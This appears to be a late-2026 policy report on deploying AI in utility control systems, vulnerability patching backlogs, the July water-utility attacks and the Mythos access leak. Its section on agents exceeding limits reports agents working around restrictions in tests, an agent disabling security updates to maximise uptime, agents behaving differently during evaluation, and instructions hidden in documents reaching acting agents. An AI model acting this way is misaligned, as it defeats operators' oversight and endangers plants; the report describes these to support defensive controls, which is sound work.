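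The concern about false answers has weakened since December 2025, because frontier models have become much better at technical work. One might diagnose a failing pump more accurately than a tired operator. But a safety device must also be predictable. Engineers need to know how often it fails, how quickly it responds, and that it will behave the same way next month. A cloud model is poorly suited to that job because its connection can drop and its supplier can update it. The restriction therefore still seems right, even though frontier models now give better advice.

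The agencies also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. For an operator, this should mean that a named engineer approves each use of AI near the process and has the authority to turn the AI off.

### Five degrees of connection

The agencies do not rank connections on a scale, but their advice can be arranged by how much a model is able to do.

| Degree | Added risk | Main safeguards | Do the agencies support it? |
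|---|---|---|---|
| No link to OT | Staff paste in sensitive plant documents or rely on a wrong answer | Rules on what staff may upload, human checks | Yes |
| Read-only data sent outward | Operating data leaks, or the link becomes a way in | One-way transfer, limited data, terms on the supplier's use of it | Yes, and they prefer this to letting AI log in to the plant |
| Advice that a person carries out | Staff follow bad advice or stop thinking for themselves | Independent readings, the normal approval process for changes, training | Yes, though not to let a language model make safety decisions |
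| Action within fixed limits | A mistake takes effect before anyone notices | Limits the model cannot change, very few write permissions, points where a person must approve, automatic fallback | With caution, and with a person involved |
| Unsupervised control | Nobody is there to catch a mistake or an attack | Independent safety devices, though these only limit the damage | They advise limiting it; they support no such role for language models |

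**Sending data out.** The agencies recommend that the plant push selected data outward, so that the AI system never logs in to collect it. A data diode can enforce this in hardware because it lets data travel in only one direction. A read-only account is weaker protection because it normally needs a two-way connection, and an intruder who finds a flaw in the server at the other end may be able to send more than requests for data.

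A data diode does not protect data after it leaves the plant. The agencies single out network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams, which stay useful to attackers for years. Even pressure and flow readings can show how a plant operates, and traces of them may remain in any model trained on them. An operator can reduce this risk by sending only the data the task requires. Hourly averages from a dozen sensors may be enough for a maintenance forecast.

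The Energy Department's voluntary cloud security profile of 1 December gives power companies a new reference for cloud connections. The profile mentions the grid's mandatory CIP standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), so a utility that follows it still has to check those standards separately.

When AI gives advice that an operator must approve, the approval helps only if the operator has the time and information to disagree. If the advice is based on a faulty reading and the control room screen shows the same reading, the operator has nothing to check the advice against. An operator who receives 200 recommendations in a shift will probably approve most of them without much thought.

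**Acting within limits.** The most concrete controls for this degree come from CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published on 29 April with four other federal departments and agencies. Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user or device gets automatic trust because of its place on the network. The guide is not about AI agents, but several of its controls would suit them:

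- Separate read and write permissions for each data point in a controller. An agent might read 300 values and be able to change one.
- A jump host, which is a hardened computer that serves as the only remote entrance to the plant network and can record every session.
- Access that expires, for example at the end of a two-hour maintenance window.
- Separation of control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the other.
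- Activity logs that leave the plant network by a one-way route.

CISA also warns that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. A controller on such a network may accept commands from any computer that can reach it. Instructing an agent not to operate a pump, or restricting its account on one server, is therefore weak protection. The operator has to block the agent's path to the pump with a firewall or gateway that the agent cannot reconfigure.

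Limits on individual devices can also fail to prevent damage when the devices act together. Ten pumps may each stay within their permitted speed, but if an agent starts them all at once, the pressure surge could burst a main. The limits need to cover the pumps' combined effect and the rate of change, as well as each pump's speed.

**Running without supervision.** The agencies advise operators to limit AI control without a person involved, but do not prohibit it. They also describe small predictive models that already run inside some controllers and help keep a process in a safe state. These models are close to conventional automation, and engineers can test them in similar ways. Using a language model there would be much harder to justify. A power company would also have to meet the CIP standards on system access, and an EU operator's system might count as a high-risk safety component from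 December 2027.

### An assistant for chemical dosing

This example uses illustrative numbers for a hypothetical plant. The plant treats 1 million litres of water an hour and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 2 kilograms an hour. Each litre of its chlorine solution contains 125 grams of chlorine, so the dosing pump delivers 16 litres of solution an hour.

The staff want an assistant, based on a language model, that watches the readings and suggests changes to the dose. The plant could connect it like this:

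1. Sensors measure the flow and the chlorine level. The controllers pass these readings to the historian.
2. Every five minutes, the historian sends 12 readings through a data diode to a server on the business network. At this point the data leaves the control network.
3. That server sends the readings to a cloud model, and the data leaves the utility. The server sends no network diagrams or login details.
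4. The model's advice appears on a separate screen in the control room, which has no connection to the controllers.
5. The operator on duty decides what to do and enters any new dose in the control system by hand.

One night after a storm, the chlorine reading falls, and the assistant recommends raising the dose to 2.5 milligrams per litre. This is good advice if muddy water is using up the chlorine, but mud may instead have coated the sensor, in which case the water already has enough chlorine and a higher dose would add too much. The assistant cannot tell which has happened from the sensor's readings alone, but the operator can find out by testing a water sample with a hand kit.

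If the operator skips the test and also types 25 instead of 2.5, the dose still cannot exceed 3 milligrams per litre at normal flow, because the pump cannot deliver more than 24 litres of solution an hour. But if the flow fell to a quarter of normal, the same pump at full speed would add 12 milligrams per litre.

The plant therefore needs an independent device to stop a dangerous dose. Here, that device is a second chlorine analyser with its own sensor, wired to a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump when the chlorine level gets too high. A flow switch on the same circuit stops the pump if the water flows too slowly. Neither the assistant nor the main control system can change these limits. An engineer has to adjust them at the device.

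But stopping the pump may let water without chlorine reach customers, so the same relay should also sound an alarm and either start a backup system or stop water from leaving the plant. Staff then have until the stored water runs out to fix the problem.

If the plant later let the assistant set the dose itself, between 1.8 and 2.2 milligrams per litre, the relay would still guard against an overdose. But the assistant's commands would need a route into the control network, and the diode blocks every such route, so the plant would have to open a connection that an attacker could also use. The plant would gain little, since an ordinary controller can already adjust the dose as the flow changes.

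Direct action by AI makes more sense where mistakes take effect slowly and do little harm. For example, an agent might schedule pumps to fill a storage tank when electricity is cheaper. If it chose badly, the utility would pay more for power, and a simple level switch could start the pumps before the tank ran low.

### Supplier contracts and fallbacks

Many operators will get AI as a feature of equipment they already buy. CISA and ASD's ACSC want them to demand contract terms from OT vendors, including:

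- a full description of the AI features and where the model runs
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- limits on where the operator's data goes and whether the vendor may train on it
- an option to run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, if the vendor can offer one
- the operator's right to turn AI features on and off

If a small utility can get a vendor to agree to only one of these terms, it should probably be the off switch, which still works if the vendor breaks its other promises. Small utilities have little bargaining power, but they can ask for the off switch before they sign, while the vendor still wants the sale.

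The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be to trigger that switch. A complete outage, like the one that followed the US government's directive in June, is the easiest failure to notice. A frozen system is more dangerous because the screen may keep showing advice from an hour ago as if it were current. To prevent this, the dosing assistant's screen could go blank whenever its data is more than ten minutes old.

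Manual control is a limited fallback for many operators. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The figure covers manual operation in general, not dependence on AI. The survey appears in the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the security community. The coalition wants resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

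An operator that adds AI should therefore keep its conventional automation working and use it as the first fallback. The operator can test both the equipment and the staff by occasionally running a shift with the AI turned off.

### Agents that exceed their limits

Three of the safeguards above (narrow permissions, one-way links and independent relays) matter more if an agent might deliberately work around a restriction, as some agents did during the summer's hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) formally named such events "SI control incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The term covers significant actions that nobody told the agent to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight.

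The definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. A utility has to prepare for those as well, and at first it may be unable to tell them apart from the actions the definition covers.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) also describes the ten voluntary practices, which run from preparation to public reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, but NIST, NSA and CISA note that they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Guidance released the same month covers how to secure the environments where developers test models, and *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed on the subject.

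Two of the practices would need some adaptation at a plant. The first is shutting down undesired activity. A utility can cancel an agent's credentials and close its gateway without the agent's cooperation, but an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave a valve half open, so the shutdown procedure also has to put the equipment in a known safe state. The second is verifying containment before letting an agent resume, which at a utility would include checking whether the agent changed any controller settings or created new accounts.

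*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a May guide from six agencies in five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. The agencies wrote it for IT and refer readers to the December principles for governance in OT, but its warnings apply at least as strongly in a plant. In one example, an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, an agent told to reduce alarms in a control room could raise the alarm thresholds.

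To prevent this, the May guide says that agents should be unable to change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the decision to a person. The guide also suggests separating the agent that reads data from the one that acts, so that a malicious instruction hidden in a document does not go directly to an agent that can carry it out. This works only if the acting agent checks requests from the reading agent, which would otherwise pass the instruction along.

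Some government work points towards greater autonomy. A planned NIST profile on AI in critical infrastructure includes, as one example of a system operators may use, agents that respond to cyber incidents on their own within tested limits. Such agents could respond quickly to an intruder who might otherwise do a lot of damage while staff are asleep. But CISA warns that aggressively isolating OT systems can disrupt critical processes and may cause a safety incident. An agent could correctly detect an intruder and still do harm by disconnecting the wrong controller. A safer first step would be to let the agent disconnect office computers but have it call an engineer before it acts on plant equipment.

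### How to test a model before connecting it

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting with simple tests on separate equipment and gradually making them more realistic. A later stage may use hardware in the loop, in which a real controller runs against a simulated process. The controller behaves as it would in the plant, but a bad command affects only the simulation. Testing then moves to the live plant.

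The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The department's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) introduced one of them, Mjölnir, in April. Users upload a model that helps to plan or run the grid, and the testbed attacks it. The results show how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails. Every model can face the same attacks, so a utility can compare two products. Mjölnir seems best suited to models that a utility or its vendor owns. A utility could not upload Claude or GPT, because their developers do not hand over the models themselves.

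Stormbreaker, which followed in July, extends the work to language models and agents. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two testing methods. In configuration transfer, testers change one part of the setup, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure the effect. For example, they might give a model the same grid fault twice, once with a tool that opens breakers and once without it. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder until the model fails. They might start with one failed power line, then add a second failure and a false sensor reading.

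This design fits the problem better than a single score, because a model that is reliable with three tools may not be reliable with 30. But the Department of Energy's announcements give no results for any model, so they cannot help a utility choose between products. Both testbeds are open to utilities and technology companies. The department's wider programme, described in *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, also works with utilities to pilot AI defences.

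Even a perfect test result leaves a lot of uncertainty. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn in the May guide that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The number of trials matters too. Suppose the water plant runs 300 simulated emergencies and the dosing assistant never gives dangerous advice. By a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. If the assistant makes ten recommendations a day in similar conditions, that could mean one dangerous recommendation every ten days. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the plant would have to repeat them after a significant model update. The relay that cuts off the dosing pump is much easier to test because it performs one function and can fail in very few ways.

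An operator can learn more by expanding the model's role in stages. The assistant might first run for several months without anyone acting on its advice, while staff compare its suggestions with their own decisions. It could then advise on routine changes and, later, on unusual ones. The May guide from six agencies calls this graduated autonomy and expects operators to reduce an agent's freedom after failures.

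Formal standards for this kind of testing are still at an early stage. The agencies observed in their December principles that international technical standards for AI mostly concern IT. On 7 April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plan for the critical infrastructure profile. The profile is meant to address fail-safe operation, graceful degradation (continuing to work at reduced capacity when parts fail) and deterministic behaviour (always producing the same output from the same input). Language models are not usually deterministic, but a conventional program can check a model's suggestion against fixed rules before it takes effect. The note gives no date for a draft and asks operators to send in use cases and difficulties.

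NIST is also revising its general guide to OT security. The September draft adds material on water systems and zero trust, and the comment period closed on 30 November.

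## Can operators fix what the models find, and who helps the small ones?

By 2 November 2026, open-source projects had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Operators wait longer, because it takes several more steps to get from a patch in a project's code to a repaired pump controller. Many small utilities have nobody to take those steps. The July attacks on water systems exploited weaknesses that were much simpler to fix.

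### What the counts mean

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. Outsiders cannot work out the number either, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without reporting it to any public list (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

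The 10,000 figure is also weak evidence about operators, because most of the power, water, telecom and healthcare organisations joined in June, after that count, and Anthropic has not reported their results separately.

The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
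| Candidates | 37,966 | A model believes it has found a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm has checked the finding |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm agreed that the flaw was real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The project's maintainers have the details; 3,225 of these reports went to them directly and may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers have replied |
| Patched | 629 | The project has fixed its own code |

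People had checked only about a sixth of the vulnerability candidates. They confirmed 94% of those, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) says the 94% figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix.

The models also overrate how serious the flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A utility that prioritized repairs by the model's ratings would give nearly all of them high priority.

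Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and is a persistent critic of the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes. The count of fixes comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches. Anthropic's dashboard, the source of the totals above, rose by 208 patched flaws, from 421 in Garrity's September analysis to 629 in November. VulnCheck's figure is therefore probably too low, but 208 fixes is still very few compared with nearly 12,000 new findings.

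Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security scanning tool, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A utility can patch its own billing scripts that quickly, but not a controller whose code belongs to a manufacturer.

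### From a finding to a repaired controller

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The project has fixed the library, but a device that contains the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues new software and its owner installs it.

Suppose a model finds a similar flaw in a library inside a water plant's pump controllers. The repair takes six steps:

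1. **Verify.** Someone reproduces the flaw, ideally on a spare controller. A plant without a spare has to ask the manufacturer to do it.
2. **Rank.** Staff decide how urgent the repair is. A moderate flaw in a controller that strangers can reach over the internet may deserve attention before a critical one on an isolated network.
3. **Tell the vendor.** The plant may have to go through its integrator, the contractor that installed and programmed the system.
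4. **Patch.** The manufacturer adds the corrected library to its own software. If it no longer supports the controller, the plant has to replace or isolate the device.
5. **Test.** The plant tries the new software with its own settings.
6. **Install.** A crew updates the controllers during a planned outage.

AI can speed up the first four steps considerably and help to prepare the tests, but installation still waits for the outage.

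Operators have limited time to fix a flaw before its details become public. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released earlier. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period makes some sense when attackers' models may find the same flaw, and it puts pressure on slow vendors. But a plant that must wait four months for its next outage to install a patch could run for three months with a publicly known flaw. Operators have good reason to ask vendors for advance warning and a temporary protection, such as a firewall rule, to apply before publication.

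### How a backlog grows

In this illustrative example, a utility has four security staff, who together can spend 160 hours a month on flaws that a model finds. The model reports 30 a month, 20 in office systems and 10 in plant equipment, and all of them are real. Checking and ranking a flaw takes two hours. Repairing it takes another four, including calls to the vendor, tests and installation. The plant has four maintenance windows a year, with room for 12 repairs in each.

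The second column shows what happens if a better model doubles the number of findings.

| In one year | 30 findings a month | 60 findings a month |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 360 | 720 |
| Staff hours available | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Hours spent checking and ranking | 720 | 1,440 |
| Hours left for repairs | 1,200 | 480 |
| Repairs to plant equipment | 48 | 48 |
| Repairs to office systems | 240 | 72 |
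| Flaws left at the end of the year | 72 | 600 |

In the first case, the staff fix every office flaw and have 48 hours to spare. The 72 remaining flaws are all in plant equipment, and hiring another analyst would not reduce that number because the maintenance windows are full. The utility would need more windows or a way to fit more repairs into each one.

In the second case, the staff find twice as many flaws but make fewer than half as many repairs, because they spend three-quarters of their time checking reports. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down are in roughly the same position.

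A sensible team would prevent this by stopping the scans for a few months or checking only the flaws in systems that an outsider could reach. The count also overstates the danger, since one firewall rule might protect against 40 flaws in the same group of controllers. VulnCheck has found only two cases of attackers exploiting any of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring for a utility with a backlog, although prompt patches may partly explain the low number.

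### Should an operator have to show that it can fix flaws?

Anthropic does not require applicants to show that they can repair flaws. The case for adding this condition is that an unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous once someone has written it down with a working exploit. A utility that finds flaws far faster than it repairs them builds up a file of exploits that would be very useful to anyone who stole it. Its reports also take up vendors' time, so those vendors' other customers have to wait.

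The argument against requiring operators to show they can fix flaws before they search for them is that the flaws already exist. An attacker with a similar model may find a flaw anyway, and an operator that knows about it can at least isolate the controller. A strict test would also exclude the organisations with the fewest staff, and many operators would fail it because only the manufacturer can write the patch.

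A fixed repair speed would be a bad condition because very few substation owners could promise to install every critical patch within 30 days. It seems more reasonable for a developer to ask applicants for a short written plan covering repairs and delays. The operator could then set the pace of its own searches, a choice Anthropic already leaves to open-source projects. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free periodic scans for projects that sign up.

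These projects have to check the reports themselves, because Anthropic sends them without human review. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used file transfer tool, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The same service would be a poor fit for a water utility with one part-time contractor, who could spend weeks on false alarms.

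### The July 2026 attacks on water utilities

In late July, intruders began taking over programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, at American water utilities. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) warned on 30 July that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since the 27th. The affected controllers were two older Rockwell Automation models that the utilities had left reachable from the internet. The intruders changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

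Some systems lost pressure and others flooded. Losing pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. On the same day, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

The attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026). State officials said drinking water quality had not suffered. In August, CISA put the national total for July at more than 100 internet-exposed systems, and SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports at least 12 affected states. One utility may own several exposed systems, so the number of utilities could be lower than SecureWorld's headline suggests. Axios' *Trump administration launches new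 program to secure water systems* (2026) describes the attacks as suspected Iranian operations.

CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. This is hard to reconcile with its own bulletin about boil-water notices unless it meant significant for the country as a whole, since a town that has to boil its water for two days would probably consider the disruption significant.

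The agencies told utilities to take the controllers off the internet, set strong passwords, accept connections only from known computers and keep a clean backup. These main remedies did not require a frontier model or a new patch. Some controllers also have a key switch, and turning it to "run" blocks changes to the program.

The harder part was finding the exposed controllers. CISA warned that some were connected through undocumented cellular modems installed by vendors or contractors, which routine scans might miss. A model that searches source code would miss them too, but someone who visits the pumping station with a checklist has a good chance of noticing an unfamiliar device with an antenna.

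A utility's recovery could also depend on its outside integrator. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* advised utilities to keep their own copy of the controller code so that the integrator doesn't have the only one. Without a copy, a locked-out utility has to wait for its integrator, which may have 20 other customers with the same problem that week.

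### Where a small operator can get help

Several programmes started or grew in the three months after the attacks. The table compares the main routes as their organisers described them.

| Route | Who can use it | Vetting | What it supplies | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Essential services, local governments, nonprofits and others with few security staff | Application form, with no guarantee of acceptance | Subsidised models, training, technical help | Utilities attacked in July checked and fixed flaws; no counts |
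| Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Security firms and suppliers; operators benefit as their customers | Anthropic works with a small first group | Models, on-site engineers, threat research | Several partners already fix flaws with Claude; no counts |
| Project Watershed 250 | Texas water and wastewater utilities | No entry conditions in the launch announcement | Free assessments and hands-on repairs | None at launch |
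| Water Watch Center | Small utilities, through the National Rural Water Association | Through the association | Threat warnings and information on vulnerabilities | None at launch; an earlier volunteer effort covered seven states |
| Managed security provider | Any operator that can pay | The AI developer checks the provider | Depends on the contract | Varies by provider |

**OpenAI's programme** is the largest by dollar value. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion worldwide, starting in the United States, and said it wanted defenders to use the subsidised access within six months. Water and grid operators share priority with local governments, small banks and others. After the July attacks, OpenAI had already offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help.

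OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* asks applicants what they protect and how the credits would help, and tells them not to include details of vulnerabilities. The credits pay for Daybreak, so a utility presumably also has to pass its identity checks. OpenAI also holds meetings for utilities. Participants in the second meeting together served more than half of the US population, which suggests many came from large companies.

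A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) may suit small operators better. MS-ISAC warns thousands of public bodies, including utilities and public hospitals, about threats and helps them during attacks. The pilot gives a first group of public sector and water staff access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help. They learn to check findings, decide which matter most and coordinate repairs, the tasks that overwhelmed the team in the backlog example.

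Anthropic's programme reaches operators through companies that already work in their plants. Its 11 founding partners, announced on 8 October, include Dragos, Nozomi Networks, CrowdStrike, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Rockwell's participation could matter a lot, because it made the controllers that the attackers took over in July and can fix its own code for every customer at once. In May, Corman (2026), founder of the water resilience project UnDisruptable27, told Congress that Project Glasswing included no makers of industrial control systems.

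Johnson reports that Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states. The company acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Sabin found that the October plan left unclear how the partners would test and install fixes without interrupting service, and that Anthropic did not specify who would pay for the computing. A small utility that hears from one of the partners should ask about both before agreeing to a scan.

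**Project Watershed 250** is a six-month federal pilot that began in Texas on 31 August. Participating utilities receive security assessments, help with repairs and "emerging defensive measures", according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot*. Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and other companies provide tools. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so the pilot would have to reach about 285 a week to cover them all. It is more useful as a test of which kinds of help work, but only if the organisers publish how many flaws they found and how many they fixed.

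**Rural water programmes** offer less technology and more personal contact. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) describes the Water Watch Center, which opened on 7 August and builds on the work of nearly 450 volunteer experts. The US Department of Agriculture also tested cybersecurity help from "circuit riders", technicians who travel between rural utilities. In a year, they completed 24 full assessments and made nearly 300 direct contacts. Utilities were most willing to take part when the help was in person and in plain language. Microsoft's *New findings show how hands-on support can improve water sector cybersecurity* (2026) describes another pilot that combined training with coaching.

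The United States has about 40,000 small community water systems. Even if the circuit riders completed 100 times as many assessments each year, they would need almost 17 years to visit them all. WaterISAC, a membership organisation, charges dues that small utilities struggle to afford, and only 1% of community systems belong to it.

Two other efforts help less directly with AI. APPA, the public power association, offers local electric utilities security assessments rather than a frontier model. GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse, would help small operators mainly through their suppliers. Anthropic's ledger listed 1,654 duplicates in November, and a clearinghouse that caught such duplicates early could save vendors a lot of repeated work.

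**A managed security provider** is the only one of these routes an operator can rely on for years, if it can afford the fee. The provider discards the false alarms and sends a short list of repairs, and the operator does not need its own account with the AI developer. The operator still has to arrange outages, approve changes, and have someone who can judge the provider's work.

For a water utility with one part-time contractor, a free on-site assessment is probably the best start, because it can reveal an exposed modem in an afternoon. A managed provider could then take over monitoring. Free model credits would come last, since the contractor has little time to use them.

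### Objections to these routes

A provider that serves hundreds of utilities may become a single point of failure. The July attacks are some evidence of this risk, because the FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside contractors, which would let an attacker repeat one successful method at many sites.

Suppose 200 small utilities each have a 5% chance of a serious break-in every year. On average, ten would suffer one each year. If they all moved to a provider with a 1% annual chance of a break-in that spreads to every customer, the average would fall to two a year, but a break-in at the provider would take down all 200 utilities on the same day. Neighbouring towns normally lend each other crews and equipment in an emergency, but then they would have none to spare.

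The trade may still be worthwhile, because many of these utilities would otherwise have nobody watching their systems. The provider and the utility can also reduce the risk. The provider can use a different login for each customer and keep each customer's list of flaws separate. The utility can keep its own backups and a switch that cuts the provider's connection, and it can refuse to let the provider send commands to its pumps.

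Another objection is that the help is temporary. OpenAI's six months of help and the Texas pilot end around the start of March 2027. The utility in the backlog example would have two maintenance windows in that time, enough for 24 plant repairs. It could easily spend its credits on finding 200 flaws and then have no help fixing most of them.

Temporary help is useful because plant software changes slowly, so one thorough search can remain valuable for years. A utility with six months of credits might search in the first month and use the remaining credits to prepare and check repairs. It should also find out the normal price before it builds the model into any daily routine. The $1 billion pays for access, training and technical support, but OpenAI does not promise to cover overtime for the crew that installs the patches.

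Free access may also tie small operators to one supplier. A utility that has trained its only analyst on Daybreak will find it hard to leave when the subsidy ends, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models showed how quickly a product can become unavailable. An intermediary can reduce this risk. Dragos and Palo Alto Networks take part in both Anthropic's programme and the Texas pilot, and a provider with access to several developers' models could switch between them without retraining its customers. The contract should still require the provider to supply the utility's findings and test results in a form that another provider could use.

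## How well does vetting keep these capabilities from attackers?

When developers vet applicants, they assume that approved users will keep the model to themselves and that attackers will not soon have something as good. Events over the past year have cast doubt on both assumptions. A group without approval reportedly had Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and by the autumn attackers were breaking into infrastructure operators with free tools and cheap models that need no approval.

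### The April 2026 leak

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic who already had some access. The group then reportedly guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to The Next Web, the group gathers information on unreleased models, and it showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

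Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Unnamed sources told Techopedia that the activity involved an external development platform, not the service that customers' programs normally use.

The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so Anthropic had either not noticed or not yet managed to stop it. Inblix's *White House Suspects China-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Powerful AI* reports that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic cut it off. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws within weeks, so two weeks was a long time to have it. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before CISA did.

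Since then, Anthropic has started keeping prompts for 30 days and has published the login and device controls that approved customers need. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September the company announced automated misuse monitoring for customers that want to store their own data. The system is not yet generally available. Monitoring might have exposed the Discord group sooner. The customer controls would probably not have stopped the group, because they apply to organisations that use the programme and the group came in through a firm working for Anthropic. Checking whether the contractor was entitled to use that particular model would have done more than a hardware key, which does little against someone who logs in properly and then looks around.

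A more serious allegation followed in June. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* relays press accounts that the worry was about SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier with access through Project Glasswing, and its suspected ties to China. The forecasting site FutureSearch put the chance that a China-linked entity had meaningful access at roughly 20%. That estimate is a judgement, but it seems fair given the thin evidence. If the concern was only about SK Telecom, there was no break-in, because Anthropic had approved the company's access and US officials disagreed with that decision.

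### How the risk grows with the number of users

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The chance of a leak rises with the number of organisations that have access. Nobody knows the true rate, but suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking its access in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of organisations.

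| Approved organisations | Chance of at least one leak | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | 86% | 2 |
| 200,000 | Practically certain | 200 |

Project Glasswing started at about the size in the first row and reached the size in the second in June. OpenAI's count of approved organisations and workspaces in September matches the third row. The last row uses the low end of the "hundreds of thousands" that Anthropic expects to need the most advanced tools. To keep the risk of a leak at 5% with 2,000 organisations, each would have to be about 40 times less likely to leak than in this example.

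Many operators use the same identity provider or managed security firm, and one break-in there could expose all of them at once. The assumption of independence leaves out this shared risk. For the same average risk, shared weaknesses make a year without any leak more likely than the table suggests, but they also make a bad year much worse. The risks also differ between organisations. Attackers will look for the weakest member, and later rounds will bring in smaller operators with fewer security staff.

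The calculation also leaves out the developer and its suppliers. The April leak came through one of Anthropic's own vendors, so it could have happened even if Project Glasswing had had no members. The leak is therefore poor evidence for Lindner's point about the size of the group, although the calculation does support that point.

### Logins and weights

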